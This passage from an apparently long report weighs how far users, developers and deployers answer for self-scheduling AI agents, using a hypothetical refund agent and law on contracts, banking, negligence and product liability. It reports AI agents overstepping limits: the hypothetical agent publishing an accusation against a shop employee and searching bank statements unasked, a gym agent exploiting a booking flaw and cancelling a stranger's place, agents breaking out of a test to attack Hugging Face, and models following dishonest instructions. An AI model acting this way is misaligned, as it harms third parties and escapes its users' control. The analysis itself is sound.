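The survey results are more encouraging for overnight work. In 97.8% of cases, participants would accept help that an agent prepared while they slept, even if they had to correct it in the morning. Only 26.7% of answers accepted correct help that competed with what the user was already doing. In one such scenario, the agent drafted a work history for a job application, which the user could check before using. Accepting a draft to check in the morning is very different from accepting that the agent sent it overnight.

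Developers who get these prompts every day have mixed views. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% that they approve by default. In the same group, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

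Yet 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and would rather answer each time, so at least some users choose frequent prompts deliberately. The figures are self-reported by volunteers, who probably overestimate how careful they are.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These attitudes fit a system that lets the refund agent check the mailbox freely but asks the user before the agent sends anything.

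Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. By that reasoning, 89 approvals of the refund agent's earlier runs would be weak evidence that the user wants run 90. The same reasoning weakens the case for giving an agent standing approval after a month of reviews, as in OpenClaw's social media example.

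They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, as well as a single action. This is particularly important in a chain of self-scheduled runs. If the user refuses the accusation in run 90, the agent might write a slightly milder one in run 91, unless the refusal also applies to later runs.

### Approving a schedule instead of each run

None of these studies compared approving a schedule once with approving each run, so any conclusion about which is better is an inference. The evidence seems to favour approving the schedule once, with some conditions.

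A good schedule resembles a plan in that it describes a course of action and the user sees it only once, while still thinking about the task. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they would examine a proposed schedule more closely than the fiftieth request to run it. However, users may reject a plan simply because it is a bad way to write the software, which would show that they had read it but not that they were looking for danger.

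Yan found that deciding in advance protected people only when the rule settled something, which is a reason not to ask users to approve a vague schedule. Users would quickly say yes to a prompt like "Follow up with the shop as needed?", and everything would still be open. The schedule should at least specify the interval, the end date and who the agent may contact.

For the refund, the user could then approve the schedule once, let the mailbox checks run without prompts, and approve each message before it goes out. That makes nine prompts instead of 126. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, so 126 prompts would take around 17 minutes and nine would take a little over a minute. Seventeen minutes isn't unreasonable for a £180 refund. The bigger problems are that the prompts would interrupt the user six times a day, including twice at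 night, and get them into the habit of saying yes.

Unlike this arrangement, asking before every run reminds the user that the agent is still working on the refund, which might lead them to check whether the money has arrived. A weekly prompt to renew the schedule would keep most of this benefit with two or three extra prompts.

The best moment to ask also depends on the kind of harm. In case D, where the agent schedules an unrequested search of the user's bank statements, requiring approval for outgoing messages would not catch the search, because the agent only reads. Asking when the agent schedules the search would work much better, since the user would see a task they never requested. This only helps if the software asks about triggers the agent thought of by itself, which Claude Code's built-in scheduler doesn't do.

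In desktop scheduling, approval of a few acts can easily become much broader. The unofficial guides recommend running a new task once and choosing "always allow" at each prompt, so that future runs can use the same tools without stalling. This is convenient for a nightly report, but the approval covers the whole tool, so a tool approved for sending a polite reminder can also send a threat. Robb's "Allow Always" for Muse similarly covered an appointment he hadn't pictured.

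### Whether a reflexive approval makes a run human-initiated

Suppose the refund user had received all 126 prompts and clicked yes each time without reading. The log would then record a human act immediately before every run, which is enough to pass the last-trigger test. The clicks also appear to pass the live-decision test, but that test was attractive because the person could use current information when deciding, and this user used none.

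One way to judge such an approval is to ask how much it depends on what the person is approving. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, and the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands:

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

An approval is therefore only about 1.12 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one. After 50 or more prompts, testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, which lowers the ratio to about 1.02, so an approval is then almost no evidence that the request was acceptable. These ratios are only illustrative, because the two percentages come from different groups of people and some ordinary prompts may also be risky.

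There is a reasonable case that a run counts as human-initiated even if the user approves it without reading the request. The user could have refused, and the run would not have happened without the click. A manager who signs every expense claim unread has still approved the claims. The user also chose not to read the requests, at least if there were few enough to read.

Both views can be partly right, because a reflexive approval can start whatever the prompt describes but can't make something the prompt left out the user's decision. If the prompt for run 90 read "Follow up with the shop?", the click started the run, but the user didn't decide to accuse anyone. If the prompt displayed the finished post, including the employee's name, the click published that post, however little attention the user paid. This distinction hardly matters for a mailbox check, because there is so little to decide.

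Oh and colleagues make a similar separation in their framework for proactive agents. One dimension is what prompts the agent to look for work (a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review), and another is how far it goes without confirmation. Adding an approval step changes how far the agent goes by itself but not where the idea came from, so a user who approves the bank-statement search in case D has permitted a task that the agent proposed.

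If any click counts, a developer who wants its agent's runs to qualify as human-initiated could add a button that users soon learn to press without looking. A better standard would require evidence that users refuse requests when they should. Developers could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request, as in Anthropic's experiment, and recording how many users refuse it.

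## What the user answers for

A user may still have to answer for what an agent did in a run it scheduled itself, even if the user never approved the run or approved it without reading the request. Contract law is the easiest place to start, because legislators were writing rules for software that acts without human review long before language models existed.

### Purchases nobody reviewed

Suppose in run 60, on day 10, the refund agent pays a claims company £40 to send the shop a formal letter. The user never mentioned a letter and doesn't see the order for it.

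In most of the United States, a version of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) would apply. It is a model statute, and according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Its rules would apply to the letter in four steps:

1. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to one, without review by an individual. The refund agent fits this definition.
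2. Under section 9, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment counts what someone's electronic agent does among that person's own acts, so the order is the user's.
3. Under section 14, a contract can form even if no individual knew about or reviewed the agent's actions. The user's ignorance therefore doesn't undo the purchase. According to the comment, the intention that a contract needs comes from the programming and use of the machine.
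4. Ordinary contract law settles everything else, including the terms and whether a mistake makes the contract void.

Under section 2(6), software can initiate an action, but the Act still binds the person. A court could therefore agree that the agent alone started run 60 and still make the user pay the £40. The timer doesn't change this, since the comment describes programs that keep acting without anyone's attention once a person has activated them.

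The reasoning behind the Act fits a language model less well. The comment treats an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, working within preset programming. One of its examples is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory data falls within certain parameters. That is close to case A, where a person decides everything in advance, but the refund user set no parameters for buying letters. The drafters foresaw programs that might learn and write their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition.

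It is also unclear what happens if the purchase goes beyond the user's permission. The comment assumes that an employee who places an order had authority to do so. For a computer, it includes no such condition, only the parameters of the computer's programming. A user might therefore have to pay for a purchase made by software when they could have refused to pay for the same purchase by a human assistant, at least where the seller had no reason to think the assistant was authorized.

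Under section 10 of the Act, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result, provided the system gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. A sole trader who mistyped a price in a message to the refund agent might be able to cancel on this basis. The section wouldn't help the user, because it doesn't cover errors by one's own agent, which mostly fall under the general law of mistake.

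### Purchases nobody could have expected

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law body, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers AI systems whose output is hard to predict. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators.

Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person needn't have known about the individual steps, and an unexpected result isn't enough to prevent attribution. For the £40 letter, that person is almost certainly the user, who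 put the agent to work and would receive the refund.

Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

A single letter probably meets neither condition. Paying £40 to recover £180 is a bit extravagant but not bizarre, and the claims company has no reason to suspect anything. But suppose the agent forgets to record the purchase in its next instruction and orders the same letter again in each of the next nine runs. Ten letters cost £400, and the total exceeds the refund by the fifth. No reasonable user would expect this, and a company that receives ten identical orders about one complaint within 36 hours should realize something is wrong. Under article 8, the user could probably refuse to pay for the later letters.

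If the agent had ordered from ten different companies, each would have seen one ordinary order, and the user would probably owe all ten. So article 8 protects users from mistakes that the other side can see. A long chain of runs can easily produce mistakes visible only to someone who looks at the whole chain, and usually only the user can do that.

### What banks now make customers accept

Both texts allow the parties to make their own arrangements, and a large company can do that through its standard terms. Several American banks did so in the autumn of 2026.

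Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agent their login details, against the bank's rules. Some agents also appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

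This evidence is fairly thin. Mills relies on unnamed sources and gives no count of such cases, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Her sources also said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so users may have requested some of the acts that seemed independent. Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* cites an estimate that banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved customers' savings to accounts with better interest rates.

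Banks have changed their terms to address AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new wording on third-party AI tools, effective 24 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new wording says that customers use agents "at your own risk", treats every transaction an agent initiates as authorized by the customer, and disclaims any duty to monitor agents. *Bankerna*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, adds that customers are responsible even when the agent exceeds the permission they gave it.

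Other companies have adopted similar terms:

| Company | Can an outside agent act in the account? | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank can limit or end its access | Everything the agent does, including acts beyond its permission |
| JPMorgan Chase | No, though it can read data through approved services | Everything the agent does, if the customer lets it in anyway |
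| Citi | No, though it can read some data through approved services | Losses, even if the AI tool leaks the customer's login details or someone hacks it |
| Robinhood | Yes, in a separate account with spending limits | "All risk" for the agent's orders |

Realtid reports that Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had both initiated and approved them. Under the contract for these accounts, the customer therefore always counts as having started the run. This determines who bears the loss, but not who made the decision. The same wording would cover case D, in which the agent acts on an idea of its own.

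Wells Fargo customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. They remain liable until the bank is notified. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on.

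A user could easily tell an agent to stop while a trigger it created last week is still stored, and the next self-scheduled run may start without that message. Similarly, Muse reportedly kept giving out Robb's address after he told it not to. A customer in this position should tell the bank and change the password as well as instruct the agent.

The law limits how much risk a bank can pass on to consumers. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, limits consumers' liability for unauthorized transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person making it the means to access the account and hasn't told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Wells Fargo's notice requirement looks much like this rule. But it is unclear whether an agent, or the company running it, counts as such a "person". The National Law Review reports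 that regulators have indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

### Access is not a transaction

IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that giving an agent access to an account differs from approving everything it then does. Someone might want an assistant to review their spending without expecting it to move money. Authorizing a transaction means allowing a particular sum to go to a particular recipient, which is more than letting the agent reach the account.

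A password gives the agent both kinds of power. The bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with it from the customer, so they give the agent the same permissions and keep no separate record of its activity.

In the refund example, read-only access to the statements for the other card would have been enough for the agent to find the £180 and stop. If the user had handed over the password instead, the agent could also have paid for ten letters or emptied a savings account. Under terms like Wells Fargo's, the user would answer for those payments too, although they only wanted the agent to check whether a refund had arrived.

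Spending limits work well here because nobody has to interpret what the user meant. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account and lets the customer set a hard limit. With a limit of £50, the refund agent could have bought one letter but not two. Robinhood's customers still carry all the risk, but they can cap it in advance.

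The banks have a reasonable case. The customer picked the agent and shared the password, and the bank can't know what the two agreed. If banks had to refund every payment that a customer said the agent had misunderstood, they would also attract false claims. But customers can't negotiate these terms, and Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than individual clicks. It seems fair to make customers pay for losses caused by an agent they let in against the rules. It is harder to justify making them pay when someone hacks the company that runs the agent, since they could hardly have prevented that except by not using an agent.

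### Carelessness towards other people

The shop employee accused in run 90 never agreed to any terms. The employee's most obvious claim would be for defamation. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. Negligence roughly means not taking the care a reasonable person would take to avoid foreseeable harm. The user needn't have foreseen the exact post, only harm of that general kind.

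The user might have been careless in the wording of the request, in the access they gave the agent, or in ignoring what it reported.

The wording of the instruction is probably the weakest basis for a claim against the user. People normally say things like "follow up as needed," and the model might not have followed a more careful instruction anyway.

Giving an agent broad access is a stronger basis for holding the user responsible. An agent needs a mailbox to chase a refund, but it doesn't need the user's social media account. Without that account or another place to publish, the agent could not have put out the post, and the user could have withheld access without hindering the refund. The user's responsibility depends largely on whether they connected the account deliberately or the software connected it by default.

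How blameworthy it was to ignore reports depends on what they contained and when they arrived. A well-known formula from an American judge, Learned Hand, helps to show why. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, he suggested that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a false public accusation does £10,000 of harm, and checking on the agent takes five minutes of the user's time, worth £2. On day 1, the chance that the agent posts such an accusation might be 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is £1, less than the value of the time. If a report two weeks later shows that the agent has started threatening the shop, the chance might rise to 1 in 100 and the expected harm to £100. The figures are invented, and courts seldom do this arithmetic, but they show how failing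 to check can become careless even if it was reasonable at first.

On day 1, a reasonable user could foresee too many reminders, a rude email or a muddled account of the dispute. A public attack on a named employee was much harder to foresee. It was imaginable, since MJ Rathbun had published an article attacking a software maintainer, but most people asking for a refund won't have heard of that case.

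By day 15, the user should have realized that the agent was still chasing the money after two weeks with no result they knew of. Anyone might then wonder whether the money had already arrived. It is less clear whether the user could have foreseen an accusation. If the agent had threatened the shop in run 80, on day 14, a user who checked its reports at the end of each week would have seen the threat about a day before the post. If the first sign of trouble was the instruction written at the end of run 89, the user had only four hours to notice it, possibly while asleep. Reading every report would have caught it, but it is unreasonable to expect a person to read six reports a day about an empty mailbox.

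A court would probably find it hard to call the original request negligent. The case against the user would be much stronger if they had received a clear warning or given the agent a public account it didn't need.

### Vague goals and dishonesty

The refund user was vague for convenience, but other people may be vague because they would rather not say what they want done. Köbis and colleagues tested this in thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025.

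In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. The researchers had other participants delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules about which number to report for each roll, some chose example data for the machine to learn from, and some set a dial between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

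About 75% of participants stayed honest when they had to write the rules, and about half did when they chose the examples. With the dial, only 12% to 16% were honest. To cheat with rules, participants have to write an instruction like "if the die shows one, report six", but with the dial they can ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport the roll.

The studies also gave language models and people instructions to cheat, and the models followed the fully dishonest ones far more often. A human assistant may refuse a dishonest request, which gives the person making it a chance to reconsider. Software seems less likely to provide that check.

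The die task involved only small sums, and participants turned a dial rather than writing an instruction like "follow up as needed". The task was also so simple that participants could see how the machine would increase their profit, while the refund user could not. The results therefore don't show that people who give agents loose instructions usually want something dishonest.

They do suggest that vagueness shouldn't reduce a person's responsibility. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a harmful result would have a good reason to describe only the goal. But treating every loose instruction as suspicious would be unfair to people who just want to save time. It matters more whether the person could see that the goal would be hard to reach by acceptable means. In the die task, the only way to get more than the rolls were worth was to lie. But polite reminders often get a refund, so asking an agent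 to pursue one is weak evidence that the user was willing to harm anyone.

### The gym waiting list

The Melbourne gym case from August 2026 is harder than the refund example. Andrew Bird asked whether he could move up a waiting list, and his agent removed the first person on it. The case didn't involve a scheduled run, but it is a useful test of how far a person answers for methods they didn't request.

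TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* argues that a person would know that wanting to get into a class doesn't mean removing someone else. That is surely right about what people usually mean. By most accounts, Bird had also asked a question rather than given an order, so the natural response would have been to check the gym's rules and tell him what was possible.

But Bird could move up the waiting list only if somebody ahead of him left or lost their place, so his goal resembled the profit dial more than the refund did. There were only a few acceptable ways to achieve it, such as asking the gym about cancellations.

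Bird also had a warning before he asked about the waiting list. According to TechRadar, he had already noticed that the agent had found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Business Today says months ahead, and The Indian Express says weeks. He therefore knew that the agent would get around the gym's rules to get a place, which made it more foreseeable that it would do so again. He could have told it to leave the software alone.

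The warning gave Bird only limited reason to expect the cancellation, though. A person could reasonably expect an agent to break a rule by booking early but not to harm someone directly by cancelling a stranger's place. It is probably fairest to conclude that Bird didn't ask for the cancellation but was somewhat careless in asking that agent for help with the list. He also tried to put things right as soon as he found out.

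If Bird had instead told the agent to "keep trying to get me in" and it had scheduled a run every night, it could have cancelled one person's booking each time. The first cancellation moved him from fourth to third, so after three nights he would have been at the top of the list and three people would have lost their places. If the agent had told him each morning what it had done, he would be much less to blame for the first cancellation than for the third.

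## What the developer and the deployer answer for

People at a software company or in an open-source project, not the refund user, decided that the agent could set its own triggers, carry on for three weeks and publish a post without asking. They made those choices before the user typed anything. If they chose badly, they may have to answer for the harm along with the user, or even instead of the user.

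### Choices the user never made

Four choices did the most to make run 90 possible. For each one, the table shows what the makers of the hypothetical refund agent might have chosen, next to a safer option.

| Choice | What the makers chose | A safer option |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent can create triggers | Yes, with no limit | Yes, but every series of runs has an end date |
| What it can do when a trigger fires | Anything the user's accounts allow | Read freely, but ask before publishing |
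| What applies if the user changes nothing | The two settings above | The safer settings, which the user can turn off |
| What the user sees | A report after every run | A weekly summary, and an alert before a new kind of act |

Each choice could support a legal claim. Under American product liability law, a product can be defective in design, and many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An end date is feasible, since Claude Code's recurring jobs expire after seven days. A seven-day limit would have stopped the refund agent after 42 runs, about a week before the accusation. But the limit would have to cover a whole chain of one-off jobs as well as a single recurring one.

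It is less clear whether an agent is a product at all. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), American courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The law firm cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a Florida federal court let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. The missing end date is part of the app's design, while the accusation in run 90 is expression, so a claim about the scheduler might succeed even though a claim about the accusation would not.

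A claim could also rest on inadequate warnings. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that an agent's actions may not be "error free or operate as you intended". That is true of any agent and doesn't help a user decide what to do about a particular one. A more useful warning, shown when the agent creates its first trigger, would be "This agent may contact people you haven't named, and it will keep running until you stop it".

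Still, no warning to the user would have protected the shop employee, who never saw the app. This is one reason the American Restatement on product liability requires a safer design, where one is reasonable, even if the manufacturer has given a warning. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer about him, partly because OpenAI had warned that answers could be wrong. The journalist who got the answer also hadn't believed it. People who came across the refund agent's post would have had no such warning.

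Negligence concerns how carefully the company behaved. Dickinson Wright expects claimants to argue that a company released, without reasonable safeguards, something it knew or should have known was risky. A company that builds agents should have heard of MJ Rathbun's article, even if most users haven't. It should also know that the agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily set up jobs with no stopping condition. The company could therefore have foreseen a public accusation on day 15 more easily than the user could.

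### The model, the agent software and the business in between

With Claude Code, Anthropic built both the model and the agent software. In other cases, several parties are involved. Suppose the refund user got the agent from a consumer-advice company, which built it from OpenClaw's free software and a model it rents from a large developer. Each of them controlled something different:

- The model's developer trained the model that wrote the accusation.
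- The open-source project wrote the scheduler, including how it labels stored instructions.
- The advice company, as deployer, decided which accounts customers could connect and whether the agent needed approval to post.

The developer and the project can each plausibly blame the other. The developer could argue that its model obeyed what looked like a user's message, because the scheduler had presented the agent's own note as one. The project could reply that the scheduler only delivered the text and that a better model would never have written it. Both may be right, since the post might not have happened without both flaws.

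The deployer is probably the easiest to sue, because it dealt with the customer and chose to use the agent. *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (Barnes Law, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his tickets. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and the correct policy elsewhere on the website was no defence. An accurate description of an agent's scheduler on a help page may not protect a deployer either.

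Suppliers of AI software, as well as the companies that use it, can face legal claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied employers with AI hiring software. The court accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent.

None of these rulings involved an agent that started its own runs. Moffatt, for example, was using the chatbot when it gave the wrong answer. Baker McKenzie (2026) found in June that few American laws or judicial decisions explicitly mention AI agents.

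Two pending lawsuits against OpenAI may change this. They follow a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's complaint lists "self-prompting" among the behaviours that AI developers were investigating in late September. The claims in both suits are still allegations, and OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit.

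If the refund user had installed OpenClaw at home, there would be no deployer. The user would have made many of the choices a deployer normally makes, such as which accounts to connect. The employee might find that nobody behind the free software could pay.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to pass national laws implementing it, and an injured person would sue under one of those laws. The laws may differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

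Agents already on sale mostly remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. But agents change constantly, and a substantial modification can count as a new product. A 2027 update that lets an older agent schedule its own runs might well qualify.

Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the directive's introductory text, manufacturers remain liable for harm if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that nobody had predicted the instruction from run 89.

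"Manufacturer" includes a business that sells an agent under its own brand, so the advice company would be one if it had put its name on the refund agent. A shop that uses someone else's agent to answer its customers usually wouldn't count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. If the advice company built such software into a commercial product, the company would be liable for the software's flaws instead of the makers.

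The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be hard for someone who can't see the agent's logs, so the directive helps in three ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the record of run 89.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
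3. If the case is still too technically complex to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes that too. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules would make the run-by-run investigation of a self-scheduling chain much more practical. But they only help people whose harm the directive covers, and the list is short:

| Harm | Covered? |
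|---|---|
| The employee's damaged reputation | No |
| A medically recognized psychological injury to the employee | Yes, including earnings lost because of it |
| £400 the user wastes on ten copies of a legal letter | No, this is purely economic loss |
| The agent deletes the user's family photos while tidying the mailbox | Yes, because private data counts |
| Sales the shop loses after the post | No, and only natural persons can claim |

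The directive therefore misses the main harm in run 90 unless the employee becomes ill. This is a serious gap for agents that work through email and websites, because they can ruin someone's reputation much more easily than they can injure them physically. The employee could still sue under national defamation or negligence law, but would not have the directive's help with proof. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

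### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The American bill that addresses agents most directly, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is a narrow one about hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. The existing federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright points out is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

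According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the Hawley-Murphy bill would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

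"Recklessly" usually means that someone consciously ignored a risk, so it is an odd word for what a program does. Hawley's own account is easier to apply because it describes what users do. In an op-ed that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes, he wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". This also suggests that "operators" include ordinary users as well as businesses.

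The bill wouldn't help the shop employee, since publishing a false post isn't hacking. It could apply if the refund agent had guessed a staff password during the night to look up the payment. The user knowingly ran the agent, but probably wouldn't have been reckless without some warning. A developer whose own tests had shown that the model could break into accounts would have reason to know of the danger, so its liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Who started the run would hardly matter in deciding whether the user or the developer was liable.

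An American version of the gym case would come closer to liability, since Andrew Bird already knew that his agent had exploited a flaw in the booking software. But private claimants need at least $5,000 in losses under the existing hacking law, and a place in a gym class is worth far less.

The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November 2026, and no federal law dealt specifically with liability for AI agents. The bill's prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and a Senate hearing on agents the day before the announcement ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

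Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that developers would be liable if their lack of reasonable care caused harm, and argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. The bill could cover design choices such as a missing end date, even without any hacking. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Under an earlier draft, summarized by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty. This might help a user whose agent wasted £400 on letters, but an agent could be loyal to its user and still defame a shop employee.

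### "Solely responsible"

Companies that supply agents have been writing contracts that shift liability to their customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause under which business customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. Meta planned to apply the clause from 30 October 2026. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, Meta later paused the rollout because of an outcry over a different clause, which would have let it scrape customers' websites.

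Meta's separate terms for its Business Agents require a business to cover claims against Meta over the business's use of the agent, including lawyers' fees. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the wrong refund policy on WhatsApp. The business may have to both answer the customer's claim and pay for Meta's defence.

Anthropic's consumer terms, which also cover Claude Code on individual plans, make users responsible for "all Actions". They define an Action as something the service does on the user's behalf "based on your Inputs". In run 90, the immediate instruction came from the model, so a user could argue that the post wasn't based on their input. Anthropic could apply the trace-back test and reply that everything goes back to the user's first message. It might not need that argument, because users are also responsible for all activity under their account.

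The terms also cap Anthropic's total liability to a user, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. Someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $120. For business customers using a feature still in beta, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at the lesser of $1,000 and a year's fees. Developers often release new features in beta, so a low cap may apply when the company knows least about how a feature behaves.

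OpenAI changed its terms for autonomous agents on 30 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, users must now give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, and they are liable for the agents' transactions. On the same day, Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. He was talking about agents much busier than one that checks a mailbox six times a day. Still, it is hard to take a duty to monitor seriously if the product appeals to users mainly because they don't have to monitor it.

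A supplier may not have breached its contract with the business deploying its agent, even when the agent makes serious mistakes. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* discusses British contracts for customer-service agents that can issue refunds. Unless the contract excludes it, the supplier must use reasonable care and skill, but this duty covers how it developed the agent, not whether each refund is correct. Good practice might include starting with tightly restricted agents, recording incidents and telling customers about known limitations. If a supplier did all this, a shop whose agent refunds the wrong people every night might recover nothing from it.

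Suppliers also set rules for deployers by contract. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. A landlord who let a scheduled run evict tenants overnight would presumably breach this policy. The tenants couldn't enforce it, but they could use it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done.

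### What a contract can't do to the shop employee

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The shop employee never accepted Anthropic's or Meta's terms, so neither company could use its liability cap or a "solely responsible" clause against the employee. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm quoted by PYMNTS, writes that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators". It adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice. The EU directive goes further and bars a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

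The terms still affect who finally pays. If the employee wins £10,000 from the developer and the user has agreed to an indemnity, the developer could try to recover the money from the user, even though the user was only trying to get £180 back. The employee gets paid either way, but the indemnity gives the developer less reason to fix its scheduler. In Europe, consumer law might invalidate such an indemnity as unfair to an individual, but a business customer would have less protection.

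Deployers can owe damages that they can't fully recover from their suppliers. If the employee had sued the advice company instead, the company would owe the full £10,000 and might recover only a few hundred dollars from its supplier. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a small company usually has to accept the standard ones.

### Who could have prevented it

Developers have a serious argument for leaving responsibility with users. Only the user knows what the agent is for. A consumer journalist might want an agent to publish complaints about companies, while the refund user just wants money back, and the same scheduler serves both. The user also chooses which accounts to connect and could have kept the agent away from social media. If developers were liable for every misuse of a general tool, they might disable scheduling for everyone, including people who use it for reminders.

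This argument is persuasive for unusual instructions and for access that the user deliberately granted. It is weaker for defaults, because the developer can see patterns that no single user can. Anthropic, for example, has data from many users and can measure how often they approve Claude Code's permission prompts, while a user seeking a refund sees only one agent and one errand.

The earlier calculation with Learned Hand's formula shows how much this matters. On day 1, the expected harm was only £1 per errand, too little to justify the user's time in checking. Now suppose a million people give the agent similar errands:

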